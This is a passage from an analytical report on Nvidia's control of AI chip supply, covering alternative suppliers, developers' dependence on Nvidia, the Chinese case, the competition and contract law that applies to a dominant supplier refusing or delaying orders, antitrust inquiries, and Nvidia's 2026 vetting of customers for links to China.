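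The same model also estimates how far having fewer chips would set a developer back. It assumes that capability rises by k, about 0.168, for each unit increase in the natural logarithm of training compute. Halving the compute lowers capability by 0.168 × ln 2, or 0.12 units, which is about two and a half months of frontier progress. With a tenth of the compute, the gap is a little over eight months.

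All of these figures are rough. The estimate of k comes from three families of Meta's Llama models, and Ho and colleagues got yearly efficiency gains anywhere from 1 to 50 times depending on which family they used. Across that range, waiting three months saves between nothing and 62%. The data also end in 2025, and if progress has sped up since, the same capability gap now corresponds to fewer months.

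A developer short of chips may also do worse than this arithmetic implies. The arithmetic assumes that the developer learns of each new method as soon as its competitors do, but the leading laboratories keep many methods secret. Some methods also help large training runs much more than small ones, so a developer that had to train on a smaller scale would lose part of the benefit of waiting. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) illustrates this with invented numbers, in which one technique makes a run of 10^20 operations 1.1 times as efficient but a run of 10^25 operations four times as efficient.

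### Buying from another designer

A developer refused by Nvidia can first turn to another supplier's chips. Nvidia is by far the largest supplier, but others provide about a third of the new supply. The quantities below are Voronoi's for the last quarter of 2025, and the percentages are calculated from them.

| Designer | Shipments (H100-equivalents) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 2,960,000 | about 66% |
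| Google | 976,000 | about 22% |
| AMD | 226,000 | about 5% |
| Amazon | 221,000 | about 5% |
| Huawei | 132,000 | about 3% |

Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) puts Nvidia's share of the whole stock at about the same level, over 66%. The estimates are most reliable for Nvidia and least reliable for Amazon, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, and most of them could be off by half in either direction.

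Google's TPU is the most serious alternative. Broadcom, which supplies most of these chips, shipped roughly 800,000 of them in the third quarter of 2026, equivalent to 2 million H100s and double the quarter before, according to Josh You's *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents*. This shows that a large second source exists, but not that Nvidia is losing share, because Nvidia's sales have grown quickly too. On paper, about 14,000 TPUv7 chips could do the 90-day run.

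Google used to keep nearly all its TPUs for itself and its cloud customers. In one week of October 2026, OpenAI said it planned to buy TPUs, Oracle became the first large cloud company outside Google to offer them, and Anthropic disclosed in its filing for a stock market listing that about $400 billion of its computing commitments were tied to them (Parekh 2026, *AI*).

Amazon's Trainium has one very large outside user, Anthropic. At the end of 2025, Anthropic had about 500,000 H100-equivalents of Trainium2 chips at a single Amazon site in Indiana, according to Epoch AI. On paper, that is enough for fifteen of the example runs at once. Anthropic signed up for much more in April 2026. AMD is the closest substitute for Nvidia because it sells GPUs to anyone, but it ships only about one-thirteenth as much computing power.

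A developer can also commission its own chip. Broadcom designs custom chips for OpenAI and Meta, and its chief executive, Hock Tan, expects Anthropic to be its largest customer for custom AI chips in 2027, according to Fierce Network's *Broadcom predicts AI chip revenue to double in 2027*. Futurum's *Broadcom Q3 FY 2026* gives 5 gigawatts of chips for Anthropic next year and another 10 the year after. By comparison, all the data centres OpenAI used at the end of 2025 had a capacity of 1.9 gigawatts. But OpenAI's custom chips won't reach that scale until Broadcom's 2028 financial year. Commissioning a chip can reduce a developer's dependence on Nvidia in three years, but it is of little use to one whose order has just fallen through.

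Nearly all of these alternatives come from the same suppliers as Nvidia's chips, so where Nvidia has reserved the capacity, Google and AMD can't quickly make more chips for the customers Nvidia turns away. Switching chips also takes work, because engineers have to adapt and retest software they wrote for Nvidia's chips, and a chip's rated speed is a poor guide to how long that takes.

The largest buyers benefit from even the possibility of switching to another supplier. The industry research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that OpenAI had saved about 30% on its whole Nvidia fleet before it had used any TPUs. The estimate comes from an outside model of private contracts, so the exact figure may be wrong. If it is roughly right, Nvidia gave better terms to a customer that was interested in a rival, whereas smaller buyers are said to fear retaliation for such interest.

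### Renting chips that Nvidia has already sold

A developer can also avoid Nvidia's queue by renting Nvidia chips from a company that already has them. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% at the start of 2024. The five developers with the most compute probably used less than half of the world's total. The rest went to smaller developers, recommendation systems for advertising and social media, and other uses.

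The best example is from 2026, when Anthropic agreed to rent chips that Nvidia had sold to xAI, a competing frontier developer. Anthropic rented all of Colossus 1, xAI's data centre in Memphis. Epoch AI puts its capacity at about 300,000 H100-equivalents, which could finish the example run in about ten days. Anthropic is paying up to $15 billion a year for Colossus 1 and part of a second site.

Most of the world's chips are in use, so a newcomer who wants to rent them has to outbid the current users. Rental prices rose by about 30% in the first months of 2026, which Epoch AI attributes mainly to Anthropic and OpenAI. By late November rental prices were falling and some servers were unsold, so a developer would have found chips more easily then. Renting gets around Nvidia only if the cloud company is free to choose its customers. If Nvidia did require some of the clouds it guarantees to accept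 only approved customers, a developer it disliked could lose access there too.

### Which developers depend on Nvidia most

Hardly any developer publishes a full list of its hardware. Hugging Face's *AI Hardware Choices are Highly Variable and Sparsely Disclosed* reports that even Epoch AI's database gives the training hardware for only 38% of closed models, those whose developers keep the trained model to themselves. The differences between the largest developers are still big enough to see. The quantities here are Epoch AI's tentative estimates for the end of 2025.

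| Developer | H100-equivalents | Main chips |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | somewhat under 2 million | Google's TPUs |
| Anthropic | 1 million or more | Trainium, TPUs and Nvidia |
| Meta's AI laboratory | roughly 1 million | mostly Nvidia |
| OpenAI | 1.7 million | Nvidia |
| xAI | 600,000 to 700,000 | Nvidia |

Google depends on Nvidia least. Epoch AI found that Google holds more AI compute than any other company, mainly because of its own TPUs. It still buys Nvidia chips, largely because its cloud customers want them.

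Anthropic built its supply on Amazon's and Google's chips, and could probably train its next model even if Nvidia stopped selling chips to anyone who would rent them to Anthropic. It uses more Nvidia chips than before because of the Colossus deal, but those chips are already in place, so the deal doesn't give Nvidia much more influence over Anthropic.

OpenAI and xAI depend on Nvidia most. OpenAI has contracts or plans with Google, AMD and Broadcom that may make it much less dependent by 2028, but most of these alternatives are not yet in use. xAI has the smallest fleet of the five, but it owns its main data centres, so no cloud company can evict it from them.

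### The evidence from China

The experience of Chinese developers is the closest thing to a real test of what happens when supply is cut. US export controls, and lately Nvidia's own limits on Chinese customers, have kept most of the best chips from them. The Chinese company Moonshot has still built a model close to the frontier, Kimi K3.1 Pro.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how long open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, take to match closed ones. It compares each open model's score on an index of many benchmarks with the date a publicly available closed model first scored as high. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337, which Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days before Moonshot released Kimi's weights on 4 November. By 3 December the lag had grown to 93 days because no better open model had appeared. The best closed model scored 368.

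Having plenty of chips doesn't guarantee a leading model. Amazon designs its own accelerators and is one of the largest owners of compute in the world, but in another of Raschka's results, its Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind. This result could also be read as evidence that supply doesn't matter much.

But China always had some chips. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought in between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. The middle estimate of 660,000 is roughly a third of China's total, which implies about 2 million altogether, a little more than OpenAI had by itself. Dozens of companies share that supply, but one of them could still get the 32,000 chips it needs for a training run of 10^26 operations. Huawei also supplies chips. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the capacity of Colossus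 2, the world's largest data centre. If Colossus 2 has reached the 1.4 million H100-equivalents that xAI was aiming for, Horinger has nearly 100,000.

A moderate chip shortage would also produce a lag of about three months. Ho and colleagues estimate that a developer training with half the leaders' compute would be two and a half months behind, all else equal. Kimi's lag is therefore compatible with export controls having worked, in which case Moonshot might have caught up with more chips. It is just as compatible with the controls having done little, if Moonshot would have trailed by three months anyway because it lacked experience or data.

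Moonshot also benefited from following other developers. A later developer can learn from published research which approaches worked. It can also train its model on a stronger model's answers, a technique called distillation, so that part of the compute behind its model is the leader's. Ho and colleagues left distilled models out of their estimate of algorithmic progress for a similar reason. Following helps a developer catch up with less compute of its own, but it helps much less with getting ahead, so a chip shortage might keep a company permanently in second place without leaving it far behind.

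The size of the lag also depends on the measure. On another index from the same testing firm, Kimi K3.1 Pro trails the top closed models by 11 to 12 points, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026). Raschka points out that the leading laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. Benchmark scores also don't measure how many users a developer can serve, which is probably where a chip shortage hurts most.

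The Chinese case does rule out the strongest version of the claim, that nobody can get near the frontier without a steady supply of chips from Nvidia's own sales channels. To learn how much that supply still matters, researchers would need to know how much compute Moonshot used, on which chips, and what it would have done with more. Seeing whether the lag grows in 2027 under the tighter rules would also help, though the lag could change for other reasons.

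### Who could be stopped

An established laboratory could survive a refusal. If Nvidia cut off OpenAI tomorrow, OpenAI would keep the chips it already rents, and its orders from other designers would go ahead. Even a year with no new chips from anyone would leave it five or six months behind, by the estimate above, while a one-quarter delay would set it back by weeks. After a year without new chips, it could well lose the lead, along with customers and investors who care about who is ahead, but it would still be training very capable models.

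A new entrant is much easier to stop. It has no existing fleet of chips, and Google and Broadcom are busy with customers ordering gigawatts of capacity. It probably doesn't know the leaders' unpublished methods either. If its methods are a year out of date and efficiency improves sixfold a year, it needs 6 × 10^26 operations to match a model that took a leader 10^26. That requires about 193,000 chips for 90 days, which would cost $1.25 billion to rent at $3 per chip-hour. If a young company raises this much and then has to wait six months for chips, it must pay staff who have little to do, and its investors may not be willing to wait. It can try to rent from cloud providers, but it would be competing with everyone else Nvidia has kept waiting. When chips are scarce, Nvidia's refusal could plausibly decide whether such a company ever trains a frontier model, though money would be the bigger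 obstacle if servers were going unsold.

Universities can't afford to train a frontier model, whether or not Nvidia would sell them the chips. Epoch AI puts the H100's original price at about $34,000, so 32,000 of them would cost about $1.1 billion, excluding the building and electricity. Universities mostly do research on a smaller scale, and for that they rely on Nvidia. Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026) found that published papers still mostly cite Nvidia chips, even though mentions of AMD's nearly doubled in a year, from 251 to 472. A refusal would disrupt that research but would not stop a frontier model from being trained.

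A foreign developer's position depends mainly on the country where it has its headquarters. If that country can import American chips freely, the developer is in the same position as an American company of its size. If the United States requires a licence, officials in Washington can stop a sale that Nvidia wants to make, and the same controls apply to advanced chips from AMD and Google. A developer blocked by these controls therefore loses the alternatives that protect an American laboratory from Nvidia. It is left with smuggled chips, chips rented abroad, and chips from Huawei, which accounted for 3% of the computing power shipped at the end of 2025.

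## What does the law require of a dominant supplier in a shortage?

If Nvidia refuses a developer's order or fills it months late, the developer has few legal claims. American competition law mostly lets a company choose its customers. European law requires more of a dominant company, and contract law helps buyers who have a binding promise of delivery. A refusal could hurt a new company most, but with no contract and no history of buying, it gets little protection from any of these laws.

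### The right to refuse

The American rule goes back to the Supreme Court's 1919 decision in *United States v. Colgate*. Colgate, which made soap and other toiletries, told shops what prices to charge and stopped supplying those that charged less. Prosecutors charged it under the Sherman Act, the main American competition statute, and lost. The Court held that a private manufacturer may use "his own independent discretion as to parties with whom he will deal", provided it has no purpose of creating or maintaining a monopoly. The ruling does not require a seller to be fair or to explain its decisions.

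Section 2 of the Sherman Act forbids monopolising a market, but not having a monopoly or charging a monopolist's prices. A claimant would have to show that Nvidia has monopoly power in a defined market, and that it gained or kept this power by shutting out rivals rather than by offering a better product.

Even Nvidia's monopoly power is open to argument. In the *Alcoa* case of 1945, Judge Learned Hand thought 90% of a market was enough for a monopoly and 60% or 64% doubtful. Nvidia shipped about 66% of the world's new AI computing power in the last quarter of 2025, by the estimates given earlier. If Google's and Amazon's chips are excluded from the market because the companies mostly kept them for their own data centres, Nvidia's share rises to about 89%. Google has since begun supplying its chips more widely, which helps Nvidia argue for including them.

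### When a monopolist has to deal

*Aspen Skiing* (1985) is the best-known case in which a monopolist lost for refusing to cooperate with a rival. One company owned three of the four ski mountains at Aspen, Colorado, and Highlands owned the fourth. For years they had sold a joint ticket. The larger company ended the arrangement, then refused to sell its own lift tickets to Highlands even at the full retail price. It had no convincing business reason for giving up these sales, and the Supreme Court upheld a jury's verdict that it had monopolised the market.

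The Court narrowed this route in *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004), whose facts are closer to a chip queue. Verizon owned the local telephone network in New York, and a statute required it to give rival phone companies access. A customer of one rival alleged that Verizon had filled the rivals' orders late and on a discriminatory basis to drive their customers away. The Court dismissed the claim and placed *Aspen Skiing* at or near the outer limit of liability. Verizon had never dealt with these rivals voluntarily, so its conduct didn't suggest it was giving up profit to harm them. The Court also worried that forced sharing would turn judges into "central planners" who set prices and quantities.

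The essential-facilities doctrine is an older argument for the same result. A federal appeals court's version in *MCI v. AT&T* (1983) requires a monopolist to share a facility if a competitor needs it, can't reasonably duplicate it and has been refused access, and if sharing is feasible. In *Trinko*, the Supreme Court said it had never recognised the doctrine and declined to adopt or reject it.

Chip buyers would struggle with all of these tests.

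| What a court would ask | Established developer, served late | New developer, refused |
|---|---|---|
| Did Nvidia end a profitable relationship? | No, it is still selling | There was none to end |
| Did Nvidia give up profit? | Not if another customer took the chips | Not if another customer took the chips |
| Does the buyer compete with Nvidia? | Slightly, through Nvidia's own models | Slightly, through Nvidia's own models |
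| Can the buyer get computing power elsewhere? | Yes, in large amounts | With difficulty |
| Could Nvidia supply the buyer without cutting off someone else? | Probably not | Probably not |

The question about profit is the biggest obstacle to a case against Nvidia. Courts treat a monopolist's refusal of a profitable sale as a sign that it wants to hurt somebody, because companies don't normally turn down profit. In a shortage, Nvidia can refuse one buyer and sell the same chips to another, so that sign would be missing even if its motive was bad.

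One part of *Trinko* favours chip buyers. The Court gave weight to the telephone regulators who were already policing Verizon and had made it pay for its failures. No regulator polices the order in which Nvidia serves lawful American customers, so a judge has less reason to expect someone else to deal with the problem. But the worry about central planning applies fully here. A court that ordered Nvidia to supply one developer would have to decide how many chips that developer should get and whose deliveries to cut.

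### Refusals with a condition attached

A buyer has a better case if Nvidia uses supply to control what the buyer does with other companies. In *Lorain Journal v. United States* (1951), an Ohio newspaper that reached nearly every family in its town refused advertisements from businesses that also advertised on a new local radio station. The newspaper argued that it had a right to choose its customers, but it lost because it was using that right to destroy a competitor.

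If Nvidia did delay the orders of customers who bought from AMD, as some in the industry have alleged, the precedent to cite would be Lorain Journal. The customer would not need a history of dealing like the one in Aspen Skiing, because the harm would be to AMD. The claim would be hard to prove, because a customer in a chip queue may not know why its order was delayed, whereas the newspaper's advertisers in Lorain Journal knew exactly why it had refused them.

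Tying is a related offence, in which a seller with power over one product makes customers take a second product to get the first. This can keep rival makers of the second product out of the market. A chip shortage would give a vendor strong leverage to do this. It could offer more chips, or earlier delivery, to customers who also bought its networking equipment, without refusing to supply anyone else. A court would then have to decide whether the customers had a real choice.

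### The European rule and the oil crisis

Article 102 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union forbids companies from abusing a dominant position. A company is dominant if it can act largely without regard to competitors and customers, and European courts presume this when it holds more than half of a market over time. The courts say a dominant company has a special responsibility not to distort competition. The article's examples of abuse include treating trading partners differently in equivalent transactions, so that some are at a competitive disadvantage, a prohibition broader than any American rule on refusals to deal.

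In *United Brands* (1978), the European Court of Justice held that a dominant supplier may not cut off a long-standing customer who follows normal commercial practice and places ordinary orders. United Brands, which sold Chiquita bananas, had stopped supplying a Danish distributor after the distributor took part in an advertising campaign for a competing brand. A European customer whom Nvidia cut off for buying AMD's chips would cite this ruling first.

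The closest precedent for a shortage is Case 77/77, which the Court decided a few months later. During the oil crisis that began in late 1973, BP's Dutch companies had less petrol than their customers wanted. BP cut deliveries to ABG, a purchasing organisation for independent Dutch petrol sellers, much more sharply than deliveries to its other customers. The European Commission, which enforces the article, found in April 1977 that this was an abuse.

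The Commission reasoned that a general shortage makes each supplier dominant over its own customers, because no other supplier has petrol to spare for them. Even if BP faced plenty of competition in a normal year, ABG depended on it in the winter of 1973. BP therefore had to spread the shortage fairly, by cutting each customer's supply by a similar proportion of its pre-crisis purchases, unless it had objective reasons to do otherwise.

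In June 1978 the Court annulled the finding. BP had ended its supply contract with ABG in November 1972, a year before the crisis, and the Court regarded ABG as only an occasional customer by the time petrol ran short. BP was therefore entitled to treat it less favourably than its traditional customers. A duty to cut everyone at the same rate, regardless of contracts, could come only from legislation. The Court did not decide whether BP had been dominant.

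Suppose a chip vendor delivered 80,000 chips to customer A last year under a long-term contract and 20,000 to customer B in one-off purchases. This year A is due another 80,000, but the vendor has only 70,000, and a new developer, C, asks for 10,000. The Commission's rule would give A 56,000 chips, B 14,000 and C none. Under the Court's reasoning, the vendor could fill A's contract first, which could take all 70,000. BP kept delivering some petrol to ABG, so the case doesn't settle whether a vendor may leave an occasional customer with nothing.

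C gets nothing under either approach, because it bought nothing last year. A rule that measures fairness by past purchases protects existing customers. Hyperscalers that have ordered from Nvidia for years are like A, while a start-up preparing for its first large training run is like C. A customer that moves half its orders to AMD for a year may look more like B when it returns.

But Nvidia couldn't rely on the judgment in every case. BP had dropped ABG before the shortage began, and a vendor that dropped a regular customer during one would look much more like United Brands. The oil crisis also lasted months, while the chip shortage is likely to last much longer. The longer a shortage lasts, the harder it is to defend a queue that excludes buyers merely because they are new.

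A developer could also argue that Nvidia supplies companies it partly owns before their competitors, which fits the article's language on unequal treatment fairly well. But in *MEO* (2018), the Court required evidence, based on all the circumstances, that the unequal treatment can distort competition between the trading partners. A somewhat worse deal isn't enough. A one-week delay would probably fail this test, but a two-quarter delay to one of five leading developers might meet it.

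### What a contract adds

Section 2-615 of the Uniform Commercial Code, the model statute on which nearly every American state bases its law of sales, covers only some chip shortages. It excuses a seller from delivering on time if an event makes delivery impracticable and both sides had assumed when they signed that no such event would happen. A fire at a chip factory or a war that closed a shipping route might qualify. If the event removes only part of the seller's capacity, the seller must divide what is left among its customers in a way that is "fair and reasonable" and tell each buyer the share it can expect.

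The section gives the seller wide discretion. The seller may include regular customers without a current contract in its allocation, and may keep what it needs for its own further manufacturing. The official comments recommend that a seller in doubt favour its contract customers and share supplies evenly among them, regardless of the price each agreed to pay. The section makes no provision for newcomers, and there was none in the oil case either.

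A boom in demand probably doesn't trigger the section. Nvidia hasn't lost capacity and is shipping more than ever. The shortage also didn't come as a surprise, since Nvidia has been forecasting it to investors. The comments treat a rise or collapse in the market as an ordinary business risk, which people sign fixed-price contracts to cover.

Demand for steel soared in 1973 and 1974, raw materials ran short, and Sharon Steel delivered late. In *Roth Steel v. Sharon Steel* (1983), a federal appeals court refused to excuse the delays under section 2-615, in part because Sharon had accepted far more orders than it could fill while knowing that materials were hard to get.

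If Nvidia has promised 50,000 chips by March and delivers them in September, and section 2-615 doesn't excuse the delay, it has broken its contract. The buyer can claim damages. In a shortage, it may also be able to get a court to order delivery of the chips, because under the code's comments, being unable to buy substitutes is strong evidence for such an order. Getting the chips in April would usually be worth much more to a developer than receiving damages two years later.

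All of this depends on what Nvidia has promised. A purchase order is only an offer to buy until the seller accepts it. Suppliers with strong bargaining power commonly accept on terms that treat delivery dates as estimates, limit damages for delay and reserve a right to allocate. The code generally allows such terms, and a customer who wants scarce chips has little power to remove them.

The section also excuses a seller that delivers late because it complied in good faith with a government regulation. Nvidia reportedly ordered a halt in server shipments in November 2026 for export checks, which is a borderline case. If the rules required the checks, Nvidia could claim the excuse, but would then owe its contract customers a fair share of whatever it could still ship. The excuse is weaker if Nvidia ordered the halt only as a precaution.

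### The inquiries into Nvidia

Nvidia disclosed in its February 2024 annual report that competition regulators in the European Union and China had requested information about its GPU sales and its "efforts to allocate supply". A request for information is not an accusation, and most of what has since become public concerns Nvidia's acquisitions and product bundling.

The American inquiry now deals most directly with how Nvidia allocates chips. The Justice Department began it under President Biden and has continued it under President Trump. It covers Nvidia's deals, its stakes in other companies and its sales practices, including whether it pressured buyers, according to Stan (2026), in *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports*. Officials are also examining whether Nvidia offered larger chip allocations to customers who also bought its networking equipment and Groq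 processors, according to 鲍 in *报道：美国司法部质询英伟达收购Hugging Face一事*, which also draws on Reuters. That would be a tying theory, in which Nvidia used access to scarce chips to sell its other products.

The allegation rests on unnamed sources, and 鲍 points out that an investigation is not evidence of wrongdoing. The same pattern could also have an innocent explanation. Huang has said that Nvidia may pass over a customer whose other components are missing. A data centre can't use its GPUs without networking equipment, so a customer who bought both from Nvidia might be ready sooner and move ahead without having been offered a deal. Investigators would need to check whether customers with a competitor's networking equipment already installed moved up just as fast.

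The department is also looking at several of Nvidia's deals. It is examining whether Nvidia structured its licensing and hiring agreement with Groq to avoid a merger review, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *The Justice Department is investigating whether Nvidia structured its Groq deal*. Nvidia says the agreement supports innovation, according to Free Press Journal's *US Justice Department Probes Nvidia's Licensing Deal With Groq*. In October 2026 officials were asking whether buying Hugging Face, the main site where developers share open AI models, would let Nvidia hurt its rivals. Nvidia declined to comment to Reuters, but EconoTimes' *Reuters Says DOJ Asks How Nvidia-Hugging Face Deal Could Affect AI Rivals* (2026) reports that Nvidia has said the site will keep working with other chip makers and cloud providers.

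Nvidia's credit support for smaller clouds may add to its exposure, since LeMagIT's *La menace d'un procès antitrust pèserait sur Nvidia* (2026) reports that it could lead to an antitrust suit. By 12 November the Justice Department had three proceedings under way that might affect Nvidia, including one about competition, according to a report by the American news site Semafor, relayed in Seyfferth's *Semafor* (2026).

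The French case is older and may finish first. Investigators raided Nvidia's local offices in September 2023 in an inquiry into cloud computing, and the competition authority later opened a separate case on the company. In a mid-2024 market study, the authority warned that the industry depended on CUDA, Nvidia's software for programming its chips, and listed supply restrictions and discriminatory treatment among the risks in the chip market. It is unclear whether the case against Nvidia includes either of those risks. On 9 July 2026 the authority's head of investigations told reporters that the inquiry was nearing its end but gave no date for a ruling (Stanciuc, *France’s antitrust probe into Nvidia is nearing its end, regulator says*, 2026). On 4 December the authority hosted its G7 counterparts in Paris for a meeting on the key inputs of AI (Autorité de la concurrence, *La France accueille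 le Sommet des autorités de concurrence du G7*, 2026).

The European Commission reviewed Nvidia's purchase of Run:ai, whose software divides work among AI chips, and approved it without conditions in December 2024. Reuters reported that around the same time, the Commission was asking customers and rivals preliminary questions, mainly about whether Nvidia bundled its products. Nvidia's standard reply to such inquiries is that it wins on merit.

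China's case is the only one in which Nvidia had already accepted a duty to supply. When the Chinese regulator approved Nvidia's purchase of the networking company Mellanox in 2020, it required Nvidia to keep selling GPUs and networking equipment in China on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms, and not to bundle them. The regulator opened an investigation in December 2024, and in September 2025 it announced a preliminary finding that Nvidia had broken these conditions and China's competition law. Nvidia said it complies with the law in all respects. American export controls bar Nvidia from selling many of its chips in China, so it may be unable to obey both governments. Because the case arose during a trade dispute, it is a poor guide to how a court elsewhere would judge a supplier's queue for chips.

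### Complaints that competition law doesn't reach

Even a successful case might not help a developer that Nvidia treated badly. Competition law protects competition between companies, and an individual company can lose out without competition suffering. If Nvidia refuses one start-up and sends the same chips to another, the number of chips and AI developers stays the same, so the first start-up would have trouble showing that the market is less competitive.

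The Supreme Court applied this idea in *Brunswick v. Pueblo Bowl-O-Mat* (1977). Brunswick, a large maker of bowling equipment, took over bowling centres that could not pay for equipment they had bought from it. A competing centre sued, arguing that these rivals would otherwise have closed and left it more customers. The Court threw out the damages because the loss came from increased competition. A neocloud that sued Nvidia for rescuing a struggling rival with a guarantee would face much the same answer.

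Qualcomm would sell its phone chips only to manufacturers that had also licensed its patents. In *FTC v. Qualcomm* (2020), the appeals court that covers California, where Nvidia is based, similarly held that harm to those manufacturers, even if real, did not count as harm to competition among chip makers. A developer suing Nvidia over a late delivery would need to explain how the delay weakened AMD or another rival, or show that Nvidia was trying to monopolise the developer's own market.

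Competition law is even less suited to complaints about safety. If Nvidia supplied a reckless developer ahead of a careful one because the reckless one ordered first, it would not break competition law, since a competitive market could have produced the same order of delivery. Members of the public who feared the resulting model would have no claim either, because they are neither competitors nor customers in the market for chips.

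Enforcement is also slow. France's investigation has lasted more than three years, long enough for several new generations of chips. American courts can award a successful claimant three times its losses, which may deter a vendor, but a start-up would still have lost the year in which it could have trained a competitive model.

### One vendor's refusal and a joint refusal

The freedom recognised in *Colgate* applies only to a company acting alone. The law is far stricter about agreements that restrain trade, which fall under Section 1 of the Sherman Act. In *Klor's v. Broadway-Hale* (1959), a small San Francisco appliance shop alleged that a neighbouring department store had got manufacturers and distributors to agree not to supply the shop. The defendants pointed out that hundreds of other shops sold the same brands, so shoppers would hardly notice. The Supreme Court held that this was no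 defence, even though the victim was one small merchant. Any of those manufacturers, acting alone, could probably have refused to supply the shop without breaking the law.

Since *Northwest Wholesale Stationers* (1985), courts have automatically condemned a joint refusal only in some circumstances, typically when the companies have market power or control something the victim needs to compete. AI chip vendors could easily meet that description, because Nvidia, Google and AMD together shipped about 92% of the world's new AI computing power at the end of 2025. If the three agreed to refuse a developer, the developer would lose the alternatives that make it possible to survive one vendor's refusal.

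A good motive might not protect vendors that jointly refused to supply a developer on safety grounds. In 1941 the Supreme Court ruled against a guild of dress designers who had jointly refused to supply shops that sold copies of their designs, and it didn't matter whether the copying was unlawful. In *National Society of Professional Engineers* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids led to unsafe buildings. The Court refused to consider whether competition was bad for safety, since Congress had already chosen competition. The vendors would have to show why that ruling didn't apply to them. European law is a little more open to such agreements. It can exempt one that benefits consumers and restricts competition no more than necessary, but the companies must prove that theirs qualifies.

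Vendors may still lawfully refuse the same customer. If Nvidia announced that it would not supply a certain developer, and AMD read the news and decided the same for its own reasons, there would be no agreement. Matching behaviour alone doesn't prove one. But there would be an agreement if, on a phone call, each company made its refusal depend on the other's.

Vendors can also legally share some information with each other. Early in the twentieth century, American builders would sign contracts with several cement makers for the same job, then take more cement than they needed if the price rose. The manufacturers began exchanging details of these contracts, and in 1925 the Supreme Court found this legal because each still made its own decisions. Chip vendors that shared information about duplicate orders or smuggling fronts could cite this case, provided they did not then agree which customers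 to refuse.

Nvidia could also lose Colgate's protection for one-sided refusals if it enlists other companies. In *Parke, Davis* (1960), a drug maker refused to supply shops that cut prices and got its wholesalers to refuse them too. The Supreme Court held that this was a combination rather than a one-sided choice. Nvidia sells through distributors, server builders and clouds, so it could hardly enforce a refusal without their help, and the more thoroughly it closes off every route to its chips, the less it can rely on Colgate. Even then, courts usually weigh the effects of agreements between a supplier and its distributors, a more lenient approach than they take to conspiracies between rivals.

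## What happened when Nvidia began vetting customers for links to China?

In 2026 Nvidia began policing its customers by using its freedom to choose whom it supplied. It reportedly removed more than half of its approved buyers in three Asian countries from its list, and later told cloud providers worldwide how much of their business could come from Chinese customers. This is the clearest known case of a chip vendor making rules for its customers. But the US government had been pressing for tighter control over Chinese access to chips, so it is less clear how far the rules were Nvidia's own choice.

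### Conditions on the H200

The first dispute of 2026 was over a January rule on sales to China of the H200, an older Nvidia chip. Under the rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security considers these sales case by case instead of presuming that it will refuse them. *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) also protects supply for American buyers and sets conditions on who can use the chips.

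One of them is a know-your-customer (KYC) check, which verifies who a customer is, who owns it and what it will do with what it buys. The Chinese buyer must check anyone who rents the chips from it, to keep out military users and others that US rules prohibit. Nvidia must send BIS a description of those checks and a list of any intended renters that are based in China, Russia or six other places, or that belong to companies based there. If the buyer is a cloud provider, Nvidia must also verify that it won't pass on the weights of models trained on the chips (the numbers that make up those models) to anyone not disclosed on the licence, unless BIS agrees.

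Nvidia would therefore have to vouch for its customers' customers. As of February 2026, it had not accepted the KYC requirement as drafted. A seller might well hesitate to put its name on the certification, because it doesn't run the data centre and has to rely on the buyer for the list of users. But the government has a good reason to insist, since it can punish Nvidia much more easily than it can punish a cloud company in Shenzhen.

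### Chinese companies outside China

The next gap concerned Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries. Sellers have needed a licence to supply them with advanced chips since November 2023. In January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) moved this requirement into its rule on chip quotas. When BIS later decided not to enforce the new parts of that rule, some sellers wondered whether the older requirement still applied. On 31 May 2026 BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirmed that it did.

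*The U.S. is closing a loophole* (Tolomia, 2026) cites a source in the chip supply chain who told Reuters that hundreds of thousands of chips had gone through this gap in about a year. An Nvidia official said the guidance changed nothing for the company, because the Commerce Department had already told it about the requirement in a letter. If both statements are right, many of the chips probably reached the subsidiaries through server builders and resellers that had received no such letter.

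The guidance let data centres keep using the chips they had. It also covered only sales, so a Chinese company could still rent the same chips from someone else's data centre in Malaysia.

### The review of Asian customers

On 13 July the Financial Times reported that Nvidia had introduced a "white list" of Asian companies allowed to buy its AI chips. The newspaper's three sources said Nvidia had spent the past few months examining customers in Singapore, Malaysia and Japan, according to Reuters, which could not immediately verify the report. More than half of its previous customers, neoclouds in particular, failed the first review and lost their approval. They could reapply after making changes.

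Nvidia's staff visited data centres, verified contracts and interviewed the people who would use the chips. They also called customers to check that the businesses were genuine, according to *Nvidia slashes list of authorized customers in Asia* (Morales, 2026). The Commerce Department oversaw the vetting and backed it politically.

Even with a high failure rate, most of the customers that failed may not have been smuggling, because a customer can fail a first review if its paperwork is poor or its ownership is hard to trace. As an invented example, suppose 10 out of 100 customers are passing chips to China, and the review fails nine of them along with half of the 90 honest ones. Then 54 customers fail, and 45 of them have done nothing wrong. Judging the review would require knowing how many customers reapplied and passed, and the reports don't give that figure.

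### The 51% rule

On 3 November the Financial Times reported that Nvidia had gone further and told cloud providers to sell at least 51% of their services to non-Chinese companies (Stan, 2026, *Nvidia tells cloud partners to cap Chinese business at 49%, FT reports*). The newspaper cited five people familiar with the matter. The limit applied only to new contracts. Nvidia had never imposed such a restriction before, and its sales force and regional teams communicated it orally.

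The July review covered three countries, but this rule applied to all of Nvidia's customers, according to ServerNews' *NVIDIA ограничила сотрудничество облачных провайдеров с Китаем* (2026). A cloud provider in Europe with Chinese clients would have to follow it. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tells data center operators to limit business from Chinese customers* reports that providers would also have to track the Chinese share of their business.

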